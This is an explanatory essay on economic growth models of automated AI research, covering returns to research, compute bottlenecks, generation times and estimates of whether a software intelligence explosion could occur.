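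Drawing on untapped talent could also raise growth. If China, India and other developing countries increased the number of researchers in the world by a factor of three to seven, income would eventually be 44 to 91 percent higher. Jones estimates that this could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Removing the barriers that keep women from becoming inventors could add up to 0.3 percentage points in the United States. Even if both effects were at the top of their ranges, growth would be only about 1 percent a year once the older sources of growth had run out.

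All of this assumes a growing population. Between 2015 and 2020, women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children, while a stable population requires about 2.1. If the number of researchers shrinks by a constant percentage η (eta) each year, the total amount of research that people will ever do is finite, and technology approaches a ceiling:

final A / current A = (1 + β · g / (λ · η))^(1/β)

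Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3, the current growth rate of technology, g, is 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers is shrinking 1 percent a year. Technology then never exceeds 4^(1/3) times its current level, or about 1.6 times. Even in Romer's model, where β is 0, the limit is about 2.7 times the current level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. Because the ceiling depends on total research effort, it would disappear if machine researchers multiplied faster than human ones declined.

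## What happens in the models when machines do the research?

In the semi-endogenous model, a large one-off increase in research effort makes growth jump and then fade over a few decades. Growth keeps accelerating only if better technology adds researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. Machine researchers might meet this condition, because better software lets the same computers run more of them.

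### A tenfold jump in research effort

In the earlier example, λ is 1, β is 3, research effort grows 4.5 percent a year and TFP grows 1.5 percent. If machines raised research effort tenfold overnight, and it then went on growing at 4.5 percent, TFP growth would jump from 1.5 to 15 percent a year, because with λ at 1 growth rises in proportion to effort. Growth would start to fall at once, because research productivity falls three times as fast as TFP rises. That is 45 percent a year at first, while effort grows only 4.5 percent.

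| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | TFP (start = 1) | TFP without the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.52 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 1.88 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.50 | 1.35 |

Growth eventually returns to 1.5 percent, and TFP ends up 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as high as it would otherwise have been.

The levels in the table come from adding up research over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the idea production function in this cumulative form:

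A^β = (starting A)^β + β · δ · (sum of S^λ over time)

In the first year after the jump, the enlarged research workforce does as much research as the old one would have done in a little over eight years. TFP therefore gains eight years' worth of growth, about 13 percent.

Growth can be fast for a decade even as ideas get harder to find. If research effort suddenly rises tenfold, TFP grows an average of 6.5 percent a year over the first ten years, more than three times as fast as in the United States between 1948 and 1973. If effort instead took ten years to rise tenfold above its old path, growth would climb to a peak of about 7 percent a year before fading.

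If λ were 0.5 and β 1.5, the eventual gain would be the same, but growth would jump only to 4.7 percent, and TFP would rise 48 percent in the first decade instead of 88 percent.

### When better software adds researchers

So far the machines have arrived from outside the model. Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, and let A stand for the efficiency of that software, meaning how much research the AI does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, research effort is

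S = C · A

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this step back to computer scientists of the 1980s and 1990s. Putting it into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

or, for the absolute improvement per year,

new ideas per year = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Suppose C is fixed and A doubles. Twice as many machine researchers can run on the same computers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Equivalently, A doubles r times when cumulative research doubles, so if r is above 1, the research workforce more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner.

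The table shows the three possibilities, with λ at 1 and software that starts out improving at a rate of 100 percent a year. (This is the rate at a single moment. If it stayed constant, A would rise 2.7-fold in a year.)

| Level of A (start = 1) | β = 0.5, r = 2 | β = 1, r = 1 | β = 1.5, r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| After 1.5 years | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| After 1.9 years | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
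| After 2 years | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| After 10 years | – | 22,000 | 36 |

When β is 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time A quadruples, so the first three quadruplings take a year, six months and three months. When β is 1.5, the growth rate halves each time instead, so they take two, four and eight years. Growth does not explode in this case, but the software is still 36 times as efficient after a decade.

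Feedback also matters below the threshold if computing power keeps growing. Suppose it grows 20 percent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 1.5. If better software did not add researchers, A would grow 20 / 1.5, or about 13 percent a year. With the feedback, A settles at the rate where λ × (20 + growth of A) = β × growth of A, which is 40 percent. So when r is 0.67, feedback triples the rate of progress but does not make it accelerate forever.

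For the whole economy, r is only about 0.3, while published estimates for AI software range from below 1 to above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its initial pace after about 17 months, and A would become infinite after about 19.

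The step S = C · A is easiest to defend if A measures the cost of running a given AI, since halving the cost allows twice as many copies. It is harder to defend if the AI also gets smarter, because the equation then assumes, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, that greater ability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. Tadepalli points out the strange implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students would, growth in ability is worth more than the equation allows. Ord thinks the equation describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

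### When people still do some of the research

The r condition assumes that machines can do every research task. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models the period before that, dividing research into many tasks, only some of which machines can do. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so the scarcest tasks limit total research output.

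Suppose first that machines can do a fixed share of the tasks. As machines become plentiful, the human tasks become the bottleneck, and total research effort approaches

S / (1 − automated share)^(1/(1−σ))

where S is now the number of human researchers. If σ is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks, this is four times the human effort. Part of the gain comes from people crowding onto the remaining half of the tasks, and part comes from plentiful machine work making up for some of the scarce human work. To raise effort tenfold, machines would have to do 68 percent of the tasks, or 90 percent if no task could make up for another at all. TFP would then follow much the same path as after the tenfold jump, with a burst of growth, a permanently higher level and no change in long-run growth.

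Now suppose that the automated share keeps rising, because machines take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. Researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and with σ at 0.5 this adds 10 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort. If the number of researchers also grows 4.5 percent a year and β is 3, TFP growth settles at

(10 + 4.5) / 3 = 4.8 percent a year

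Growth more than triples, then stays at that higher rate. People would still do a tenth of the tasks after 46 years.

This result also requires machines to stay plentiful, so their number must grow more than 14.5 percent a year. In the model, machines are ordinary capital, which grows only about as fast as output, so they would soon become scarce. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then depends on how fast machines accumulate and improve. Laboratory equipment could easily become such a bottleneck. Computing power is less likely to, because the number of transistors on a chip grew 35 percent a year for four decades.

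When machines can do all the tasks, human researchers no longer limit progress. New ideas per year are K · A^(1−β), where K is the stock of machines. Better technology raises output, and people invest part of that output in more machines, so K grows along with A. The growth rate explodes if β is below 1. This is the software condition with λ at 1, except that the machines multiply through investment instead of more efficient code. For other values of λ, Trammell and Korinek find that λ must still exceed β.

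With β around 3, automating research alone would therefore not produce explosive growth. In a revised version of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up this change but might not produce it alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a model with many research sectors, that the condition for explosive growth is easier to meet when several feedback loops reinforce one another.

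### Does automation have to be complete?

Full automation makes such a sharp difference only because σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough to make growth explode. With β at 0.5, this happens once machines do half the tasks in both research and production. With β at 3, if machines did half the research tasks, they would also have to do more than five-sixths of the production tasks.

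If σ is above 1, human researchers are not essential, and growth can explode just from people accumulating more machines, without any new automation. Aghion and colleagues assume that σ is below 1 partly because no such explosion has happened. Trammell and Korinek think economists dismiss these cases too readily because they habitually study only models with roughly constant growth. They also show that an explosion would still need r above 1, so the past absence of one is weaker evidence about σ than it seems. Even a good historical estimate of σ would be based on tools like microscopes and calculators, which could not replace a scientist's judgement.

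Tadepalli finds a way for progress to accelerate forever even with σ below 1 and some tasks always left to people. In the earlier case, machines took over 5 percent of the remaining tasks a year however fast technology was improving. Tadepalli lets automation depend on technology instead, so faster progress also brings faster automation. Each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the human share of tasks by μ (mu) percent and raises the research done per unit of computing power by η percent. (This η is unrelated to the rate at which the number of researchers shrinks.) With computing power and the number of people fixed, progress accelerates forever if

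λ · η > β and λ · μ > (1 − σ) · β

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit progress. If only the range of automated tasks expands, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each. If λ is 1 and σ and β are both 0.5, each doubling of technology must raise the research per unit of computing power by more than 41 percent and automate more than 16 percent of the remaining human tasks.

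Incentives could still stop the acceleration. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which innovation takes two steps and machines can do only the first. As machines speed up that step, each new product loses its market to the next one sooner. Firms then earn less from paying people to do the second step, and in the extreme case they stop paying for it and innovation stops. Public funding or stronger patents could presumably counter this.

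### What a mathematical singularity is

A mathematical singularity is a date at which an equation gives an infinite value, such as the two-year mark when β is 0.5. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite value to come true. The equation must stop holding before the date it predicts, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, computers can only run so fast, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The equation can still be useful until then. In the example, five weeks before the singularity, software is already 400 times as efficient as it was at the start.

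A few measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite if the system is 100 percent reliable at just one kind of task.

The choice of measure also affects whether growth looks exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite on some date, is less sensitive to this choice because the quantity's logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

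### Ord's objection: each round of improvement takes time

Ord argues that the standard equations make singularities look too easy to reach. They set the yearly improvement in A proportional to A raised to some power, here 1 + λ − β. If the power is above 1, even at 1.001, A becomes infinite at a finite date. The equations therefore can't represent growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

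In other equations, growth accelerates without limit but A stays finite at every date. Suppose the yearly improvement is A · log A, so that the growth rate is log A. If growth starts at 100 percent a year, A is about 6 times its starting level after one year, 600 times after two and 200 million times after three. When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and the times add up to two years. With A · log A, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

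Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But the equation would no longer hold if there were even slight duplication, or if ideas got slightly harder to find. Ord says the case would be little more than an interesting footnote without a second argument.

The second argument is that the equations leave out a delay. In them, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A cannot become infinite by that date.

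For a singularity, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum, while A still grows without limit. If generations took 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is infinite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of the first kind in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and reach infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could keep shrinking like this.

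Trammell (2026) makes a related objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In the idea production function, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them. But some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and researchers must divide the work and share their results. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as research effort, the r condition still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion would be delayed. If the tools improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell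 suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

### How much this changes a forecast

Fixed cycles rule out infinity, but they may not delay fast progress by much. When β is 0.5, software in the original version becomes 1,000 times as efficient after 23 months. If each cycle instead adds what the equation gives at the growth rate when that cycle began, this takes 28 months with one-month cycles and 36 months with three-month cycles.

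Those figures depend on each cycle bringing a larger percentage improvement than the last. Ord finds it quite plausible that the percentage would stay about the same. If each cycle improved software by 10 percent and AI shortened the cycle from a year to a month, growth would rise from 10 to 214 percent a year. Growth would accelerate while the cycles were getting shorter, then hold steady, then slow as software approached its limits.

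A forecaster can check when the standard equation stops being reliable by comparing its doubling time with the length of a cycle. In Chan and colleagues' example, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast, while training a leading model can take three months or more. AI developers may avoid some of this wait by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient. But if most improvements need a new training run, the equation probably fails well before the 17-month mark.

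Ord therefore wants AI companies to report their generation times. An r above 1 over the past few years is evidence that progress would accelerate at first, but not of how long the acceleration would last. If automation made research ten times as fast, each year would bring ten years of progress at the earlier pace, even if progress then stopped accelerating.

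## Do returns diminish too fast in AI research itself?

With computing power fixed, AI software can improve at an ever faster pace only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Most published estimates of r for software are between 0.8 and 4. That is well above the 0.3 or so for the whole economy, but most of the margins of error include 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very fast, and adjusting for that could bring most of them below 1. The most detailed recent estimate, from October 2026, is almost exactly 1.

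### How to measure r for software

Researchers usually measure software progress by choosing a fixed task and tracking how much computing power it takes. If a program from 2023 gets the same score as one from 2022 with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled. They then compare this progress with the growth of research effort. When both grow steadily,

r = time research effort takes to double / time efficiency takes to double

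Suppose the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 8. Then each doubling of researchers brings 12/8, or 1.5, doublings of efficiency, so r is 1.5.

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured gains in its efficiency by the speed-up that would have improved its play by the same amount, and research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, a ratio that would make r about 2.4. But this ratio is reliable only when growth is steady, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. A statistical model that allows for such jumps gave an r of only 0.83.

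Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of the other four fields. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used the field's growth rate to narrow it.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
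| Computer vision | Doubles every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Doubles every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Doubles every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The intervals are 95 percent for chess and 90 percent for the rest. Computer vision and reinforcement learning are the closest to modern AI research. Both central estimates are above 1, but neither interval rules out a value below 1. Having only one growth rate per field also makes it impossible to check whether the model fits.

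### Estimates for language models

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, used these figures and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7 percent a year, which makes r about 4.

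Eth and Davidson argued that r for AI is probably higher than estimates from efficiency alone. Efficiency on a fixed task doesn't measure entirely new abilities, and many estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better prompts. They thought correcting for each omission might double the estimate of r. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which would make AI software research more like chip research, where r is about 5, than like research in the whole economy. But the two doublings are judgements, and without them most of the evidence is much closer to 1. Eth and Davidson also lowered their range to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed computing power.

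An r slightly below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year.

Later estimates are not fully independent of these. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts r at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Like Eth and Davidson's estimate, it relies heavily on the same work by Epoch AI, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence.

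In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models in two ways. When they counted published papers as research effort, r was 1.89 for language models, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision. But a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which owe much to work on computer vision.

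Their other method used OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff doubled about every 10 months and computing power about every 6.5 months. Computing power made up roughly two-thirds of research costs, so the two together doubled about every 7.2 months. Software efficiency doubled every 7.6 months, which makes r about 0.95. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.3.

Neither figure includes research outside OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill think staff and computing power probably grew more slowly at universities than at AI companies. Including universities would therefore lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r.

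### Researchers and computing power grew together

AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Steady growth in staff, computing power and efficiency fits either explanation. The additional researchers may have had most of the new ideas, in which case machine researchers could have even more, even with a fixed number of computers. But if progress depended on the experiments that additional computers made possible, the new researchers would have achieved little without them, and machine researchers might face the same limit.

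Erdil and colleagues show how serious this kind of problem can be with the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole American economy. TFP and research effort both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.97, so 66 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The data don't even firmly establish that research effort affects TFP (p = 0.13). Economists who assume that it does can still estimate the ratio λ/β, but AI forecasters also need to know how much of the research effort came from people and how much from computers.

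Estimates of efficiency growth also differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects them, as does Tadepalli. The table shows the r that each estimate would imply if research effort grew as it did at OpenAI, counting either staff alone or staff and computing power together.

| Measure of efficiency | Time to double | r, staff alone | r, staff and computing power |
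|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models, leaving out gains that depend on scale | About 8 years | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training image classifiers | 9 months | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Training language models | 8.4 months | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Running language models on a science test | 7.1 months | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| All language model software, lower estimate | 6.6 months | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| All language model software, higher estimate | 3.6 months | 2.7 | 2.0 |

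The individual estimates are also imprecise. The 8.4-month figure comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and its 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The figure for running models comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a year and a half, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

The lowest estimate differs from the others because it leaves out most of the progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on how much computing power is used contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

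This doesn't mean that AI software has barely improved, since developers train models at large scale and get the larger gains. But if computing power stopped growing, they might find fewer innovations that produce such gains. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Researchers may have made easy discoveries each time more computing power let them work at a larger scale. If so, returns at a fixed scale would diminish faster than past data imply.

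### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers might have to wait for the same limited supply of computers. Unless careful reasoning can replace most experiments, computing power would limit progress however many researchers there were.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. The relevant number is again an elasticity of substitution, σ, but here it applies to researchers and research computing power instead of to different tasks. In their model, the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ:

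- if σ is above 1, r must be above 1
- if σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by researchers' share of research costs must be above 1
- if σ is below 1, β must be below zero, so ideas would have to get easier to find

The last condition is very hard to meet, because a β below zero would mean that a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill put researchers' share of costs at about a third, which would reduce their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and bring all their other estimates below 1.

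To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rose 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee. This suggests that σ is 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

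They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, because leading AI models keep getting larger and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

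The two versions disagree because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If computing power costs a tenth as much but the largest models need a hundred times more of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. This probably means that it is easy to use in place of other inputs if the relevant price is that of computing power, which fell, but that companies can't do without it if the relevant price is that of a large experiment, which rose.

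Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, with a different calculation of computing prices. The estimate for large experiments has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research and assumed that it was always a third of the computing power for training. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took 10 percent of the computing power for research and development and experiments took the rest.

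Even if σ is below 1, computing power may not limit progress straight away. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, but no faster. If σ were 0.5 and the formula gave researchers and computing power equal weight, the limit would be a factor of 2. Both values rule out endless acceleration in this model, but they imply very different amounts of progress over a decade.

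Better software could also relieve the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose an improvement halves the computing power that a machine researcher and an experiment each need. The same computers can then support twice as many of both, so experiments don't become scarcer relative to researchers, and the usual condition that r must exceed 1 applies again, whatever σ is. Whitfill and Wu assume that this doesn't help with full-size experiments, because better algorithms improve the largest models as much as they improve the experiments, so a company can run only the same number of experiments at that scale.

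The dispute is therefore largely about whether experiments must grow along with the best models. Forethought defends small experiments by pointing out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Machine researchers could also check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result was clear. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering a method that works only at that scale, and Gundlach and Josephson's findings suggest that many of the best methods work only at large scale. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on computing power is mixed.

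### Capability and efficiency must both improve

All of these estimates treat AI software as a single quantity. Tadepalli separates it into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power). Improving only one of them cannot sustain an acceleration.

The two conditions for endless acceleration, which the previous section gave as inequalities, can each be written as a return that must be above 1:

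efficiency returns = λ · η / β

capability returns = λ · μ / ((1 − σ) · β)

As before, η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency, μ measures how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks left to people, and σ applies to research tasks. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates, so very fast gains in capability cannot compensate for slow gains in efficiency.

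None of the parameters needs a separate estimate apart from σ. As with r, growth rates are enough. For efficiency, Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to the cost of running language models on a science test. The rest of the weight went equally to the figures for training image classifiers, training language models and training language models without the gains from scale. On average, efficiency doubles about every 9.04 months. Staff at leading AI companies has doubled about every 9.67 months since late 2022, so

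efficiency returns = 9.67 / 9.04 = 1.07

Each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that keeps growth constant.

Capability is harder to measure because no complete public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes in 50 percent of attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to more computing power.

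To turn longer horizons into a share of research, one must know how work is divided between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution and fits it to 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. Under this fit, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. At the recent pace, software progress alone removes about 69 percent of the remaining human work each year. With σ at 0.61, the capability condition requires only about 28 percent a year, so capability returns are 3.45, well above 1.

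Almost every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew each one at random from a plausible range and repeated the calculation 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

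In 49 percent of the simulations, both returns exceeded 1 and produced a software intelligence explosion. Only efficiency improved too slowly in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

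The estimate of capability returns may be less secure than it looks. Only 15 of METR's 96 timed tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the calculation assumes that the same pattern continues for projects that take months. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli took the value of 0.61 from a model of AI automation that relies on economy-wide data on capital and labour. If σ were zero, capability returns would fall to about 1.35, or to about 0.5 if the distribution of task lengths were also at the unfavourable end of its range.

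Estimates of efficiency returns depend just as much on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli's main estimate counts only staff at leading companies, which leaves out people elsewhere whose published ideas those companies use. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, which grew only about 23 percent a year, would raise the estimate above 4. Counting computing power for experiments alongside staff would lower it to 0.8.

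The model includes only the computing power that runs the machine researchers, not the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments. Its 49 percent figure therefore assumes that neither training nor experiments hold up progress, and adding those limits would lower it. Correcting other omissions could raise it. In Tadepalli's model, machines never take over every research task, and if they became better than any person at choosing what to work on, this would count only as greater efficiency on that task.

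### Returns may change as AI improves

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of the general ability of AI models. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough estimate, based on gains that AI engineers report, is about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising.

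This is compatible with Tadepalli's result. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress can sustain itself at AI's present level of ability, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if recent trends continued and people did less and less of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might begin and then stop. Some parts of AI software are close to a limit. If a program already runs a chip at 50 percent of its theoretical speed, research can at most double that. AI may also improve only some of the steps in training a model. If two steps each use half of the computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total falls only by about half, and further progress depends on the other step. AI will probably help most with work whose results are quick to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with finding new model designs.

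### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies could settle some of these questions with data they already have. The most useful figure would be how fast their own leading models are becoming more efficient, since outside estimates of training costs have been especially uncertain for models released after 2024. Tadepalli's analysis shows that the supply of machine researchers depends most on how much computing power a model needs to run at a fixed level of performance. Companies could measure this by giving each new model the same research tasks and recording how much computing power it needs to reach the same standard.

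Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI systems that do research. There are no public figures for the last. They would also like separate counts of researchers and engineers, because a company's total headcount includes salespeople and administrators. With several years of such data, economists could calculate the growth of research effort directly instead of guessing it from staff numbers at one or two companies.

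Better records would not fully separate the effects of researchers and computing power if companies kept increasing both together, so Ho and Whitfill propose that a company give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. If those with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many, a shortage of computing power would be unlikely to stop machine researchers. If they found about a tenth as many, adding researchers without adding computing power would achieve little.

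Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Checking whether an idea works at the largest scale can require training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

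## Could faster AI research speed up the whole economy?

A software intelligence explosion could leave most of the economy growing at its usual pace, because better AI software does not by itself build houses or treat patients. Economy-wide growth could still accelerate if AI replaced workers in general, because output could then buy more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues combine this feedback loop with the one in AI research and find that growth can become explosive once machines do as little as 13 percent of tasks. That threshold depends heavily on how fast computer chips have improved and how easily machines can substitute for scarce human work. Other economists accept that growth may accelerate but expect research to contribute little to the acceleration.

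### How output could buy workers

When output rises, an economy can buy more machines but not more people, so investment runs into diminishing returns. Before about 1800, higher output also led to a larger population, and economic growth accelerated.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI able to replace workers would restore the old loop. Firms could buy everything they need to expand, including labour. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that money can buy rise by 1 percent. If a second factory with the same equipment and the same AI workers produces as much as the first, d is 1. The larger economy can also afford 1 percent more research, which eventually raises TFP by r percent. Growth accelerates if

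r + d > 1

With r at 0.32, the value for the whole American economy, the total is 1.32. Doubling all the inputs would then eventually multiply output by about 2.5, which is more than enough to double the inputs again. Ideas still get harder to find in this calculation, but d is so close to 1 that research needs to contribute very little.

Land and other inputs that nobody can manufacture would lower d. Growth could still accelerate with d as low as 0.68, which means, roughly, that it could do so even if such inputs made up almost a third of costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people have built on only about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land and use about a thousandth of the energy in sunlight. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold before land ran short, even if nobody learned to use it more efficiently. At 30 percent a year that would take about 18 years, so limits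 on land and energy would not prevent explosive growth from starting, though they would eventually stop it.

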